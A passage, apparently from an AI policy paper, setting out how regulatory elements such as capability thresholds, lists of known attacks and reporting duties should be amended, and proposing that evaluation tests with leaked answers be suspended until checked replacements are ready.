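| Capability thresholds | An amendable annex, with a recalculation whenever the tasks change | The Commission | Developers lobby for a higher threshold |
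| Lists of known attacks | A short expiry date | The drafting committee | Repeated extensions |
| Reporting and record-keeping | An ordinary five-year review | A standards body | Little, as these duties change slowly |

Emergency changes are best suited to tests that have stopped working altogether, for example because their answers have leaked. Suspending such a test takes one decision and little drafting, whereas a replacement written in a week could easily contain new faults. Until a checked replacement is ready, developers could follow the general duty to use state-of-the-art methods.
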